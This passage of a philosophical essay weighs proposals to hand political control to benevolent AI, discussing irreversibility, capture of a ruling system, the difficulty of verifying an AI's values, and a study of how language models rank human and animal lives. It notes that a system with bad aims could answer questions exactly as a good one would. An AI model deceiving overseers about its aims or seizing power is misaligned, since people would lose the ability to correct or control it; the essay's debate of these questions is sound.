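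Tasioulas's second argument is about wellbeing. He thinks a good life consists of successfully engaging in worthwhile activities, not of pleasant states that other people cause in us, so a government that put a happiness drug in the water supply could make people content without giving them good lives. He extends this to politics, where taking part in decisions affirms that citizens are free and equal. A wise AI that arranged everything well would leave us less to take part in.

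How much this is worth probably depends on the stakes. Suppose human judges reach the right verdict in 85 of 100 cases and a robot judge in 95. Many people might accept ten extra mistakes over parking fines to face a human. If the cases were murder trials in a country with the death penalty, most innocent defendants would surely ask for the robot. Price and Vold, in *Living with artificial intelligence*, describe this as a trade-off between safety and autonomy. We want machines to be ethically better than we are for safety, but they might then have to police our values.

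Critics of the handoff essay also point out that control over one's own life differs from control over society. One voter among 50 million already decides almost nothing by herself, and under a wise and permissive AI government she might have more say over her own work and free time than she has now. But she would lose her share in a people that governs itself. She may value that share even if her vote hardly ever matters to the result, much as a singer may value her place in a choir that would sound the same without her.

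Williams's idea of a ground project offers another way to describe the loss. *The Journal of Prompt-Engineered (Moral) Philosophy* (2025) applies it to philosophers who use AI, arguing that how a person thinks can itself be part of a ground project. It concludes that integrity requires philosophers to be open about the help they get, a much weaker demand than refusing the help. Someone whose life's work is thinking about justice could carry on after handing control to AI, as people still play chess although computers play it better. But if no decision ever depended on her conclusions, politics would be more like debating as a hobby.

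The case for self-rule is strongest when there is no single best answer. If beauty and welfare are incommensurable, or two options are on a par, even a perfect judge could not find one right choice. Tasioulas suggests that we may have good reason to leave such choices to people, who express and develop their characters by making them. People could then choose freely without making the outcome worse. A wise system could rule out any plan that is worse than another no matter how much weight we reasonably give to beauty, and let us choose among the rest.

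*AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) gives a related reason for caution. Jean-Paul Sartre described a student torn between staying with his mother and leaving to join the Free French. If the student had found the choice easy, we would think something was wrong with him, and we may likewise be reluctant to trust an AI that never finds a choice hard. That reluctance doesn't settle the matter, since a calm surgeon may be better than an anguished one. But an AI that always ranks its options exactly might be assigning precise weights where no precise weights are correct.

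None of this gives humans a right to decide everything. If digital minds are citizens too, they have the same claim as humans to take part in decisions that govern their lives. Self-rule therefore supports sharing power with them, and gives us very little claim to rule distant galaxies where no human lives. Adelstein's bargain divides power by distance, and Tasioulas's examples suggest also dividing it by the kind of decision, with AIs setting vaccine doses and people deciding how they want to live together.

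### How far are these systems like Williams's aliens?

*Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development* (2026) lists aliens as only one of several partial analogies for our relation to a superior AI, along with the relations between parents and children, humans and animals, and ordinary and biologically enhanced people. Carlsmith describes an argument that advanced AI is frightening because it would be like a second, more powerful species on Earth. He likes the comparison but says it is far from airtight. AI differs from Williams's managers in three ways that affect the case for handoff.

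We build AI systems, so we can test them first or choose not to create them, which nobody could do with the managers. Building them also creates a danger that Williams did not have to consider, because nobody owned the managers. Critics of the essay object that companies and governments can rewrite an AI's aims at any time. A government could create a billion loyal digital voters before an election, or seize the one system that runs every institution. Adelstein would restrict AIs that serve one party's narrow interests, or require leading models from rival companies to agree on a plan. Agreement between the models would be reassuring only if they were independent, but models trained on much the same text may make the same mistakes.

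The systems also learn from human culture. Il Foglio's *What if AI didn’t want to destroy us* (2026) compares language models to Adam Smith's spectator, who learns from experience, and suggests that the models may manage to imitate us. The subtitle of *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) makes the bolder claim that what people write about AI can cause "self-fulfilling (mis)alignment". Chakrabarti hopes for a similar reason that his letter will be included in training data. An AI that has absorbed our novels and songs is less alien than the managers, so people who fear the loss of human art or loyalty to humanity have somewhat less to fear from it.

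Adelstein wants AIs to rule partly because people make terrible moral mistakes, but a system that learns from us may learn those mistakes too. We gain more by handing control to a system that resembles us less, but we also have more reason to worry about its values.

Handoff may also be irreversible. Adelstein replies that human control can be irreversible too, since people have kept harmful institutions going for very long periods. He would like a legal process for people to take power back, at least if handoff happens early. Forethought's summary of a later podcast reports that he also discussed whether we should instead "tie ourselves to the mast". If the system controlled the courts and the power stations, a legal process would do little unless the system chose to obey it.

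People who keep control can usually hand it over later, but a handover may be impossible to reverse. Suppose again that success is worth 100 and failure −100. If the chance of success is 75% today, handing over control has an expected value of 50. If fifty years of testing would raise the chance to 95%, the expected value would rise to 90, so waiting is better unless the delay itself loses more than 40. In a future that could last for millions of years, a fifty-year delay may lose very little. Adelstein answers that there may not be time to wait, and that steps to prevent handoff now could make it less likely ever to happen. These concerns are a reason to test quickly, but they do not make an untested system safe.

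Permanence also makes small risks add up. If there were a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that somebody captured or corrupted the ruling system, the chance of it lasting a thousand years without this happening would be about 37%. Human governments fail more often than that, but they do not usually all fail at once.

### Would we know a benevolent system if we had one?

Someone has to find out whether an AI system is benevolent before handing it control. Adelstein thinks we will probably be able to check, and jokes that in 500 years we will either know whether we have solved the problem or be dead. But our survival would not show that the system was benevolent, since it could still be indifferent to beauty or cruel to other digital minds.

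Checking whether a system is good at moral philosophy may be harder still. *Against Coercion* (2026) compares moral truth to mathematics, where humans, AIs and extraterrestrials should all arrive at the same theorems. If there are objective moral truths and AIs can track them, humans and AIs might come to share them without coercion. But philosophers have no procedure for checking answers in population ethics the way mathematicians can check a proof they could not have found themselves. Bentham's Bulldog, in *Can AI do philosophy?*, accepts that philosophical answers are generally unverifiable and claims only that success is reasonably likely. According to Forethought, his interviewer, Fin Moorhouse, doubted that AIs could evaluate their own philosophy as well as the plan requires.

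Two of the six conditions are also in tension. We would first check that a system shares our values, and then want it to tell us where our values are wrong. If it disagreed with us about wild animals, we would have to decide whether it had discovered a moral truth or failed the first check. We could not settle this by asking the system, since one with bad aims would give the same answer.

Conitzer, in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, doubts that we even have the concepts to tell a superintelligence what we want. He imagines humans whose purpose is to serve ants. In one story, the humans enjoy killing anteaters so much that they breed them on farms and release them near the ants' nests. The ants could not have foreseen this and cannot understand it afterwards. In another, the ant hill is sacred and humans may not alter it, but they fill the galaxy with laboratories to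 protect it. In a third, a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences argues about what ants would want if they understood physics, and decides that some of them would like to travel near the speed of light.

The laboratories resemble Adelstein's bargain because the ants keep their home while someone else uses the rest of space. The Council resembles his plan to let AIs work out an improved version of human values. The analogy may be too pessimistic, because people, unlike ants, can describe their values and argue about them. Even so, a system could be sincerely devoted to us and still do things in our name that we would never have agreed to.

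Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne raise a more basic doubt about whether humanity can survive powerful AI by giving it human values, partly because AIs may form goals that conflict with ours. If this doubt is justified, the kind of system needed for handing over control may never exist.

By Adelstein's own standards, present AI systems are not ready to hold power. He says that Claude is not coherent enough to do a president's job, and that today's models lack stable preferences, make things up and struggle with long tasks. He suspects that he would generally prefer Claude's decisions to those of most presidents if it were coherent enough, and he finds present systems "nicer, friendlier, and more reflective than people". But friendliness in conversation is weak evidence of what a system would do with power, since developers train models to be agreeable.

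*Speciesism in AI* (2025) compared how language models and people value human and animal lives. On a questionnaire about attitudes to animals, most models showed slightly less open bias in favour of humans than the average person. But when they had to choose between saving one human and saving many dogs or pigs, they chose the human more consistently than people did. Another test offered a choice between a human and a chimpanzee, and varied the mental abilities of each. People chose the human regardless. The models had no preference when the two were equally able, and often chose the more able one, even when that was the chimpanzee.

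Newer models may answer differently, and answers to a dilemma do not show how a system would act. But these models seem to use something like the test of mental powers that Williams rejected, and they apply it more strictly than most people would. People with severe cognitive disabilities would have good reason to fear a government that ranked lives this way. Everyone else would also have good reason to fear it if it were far more intelligent than any human.
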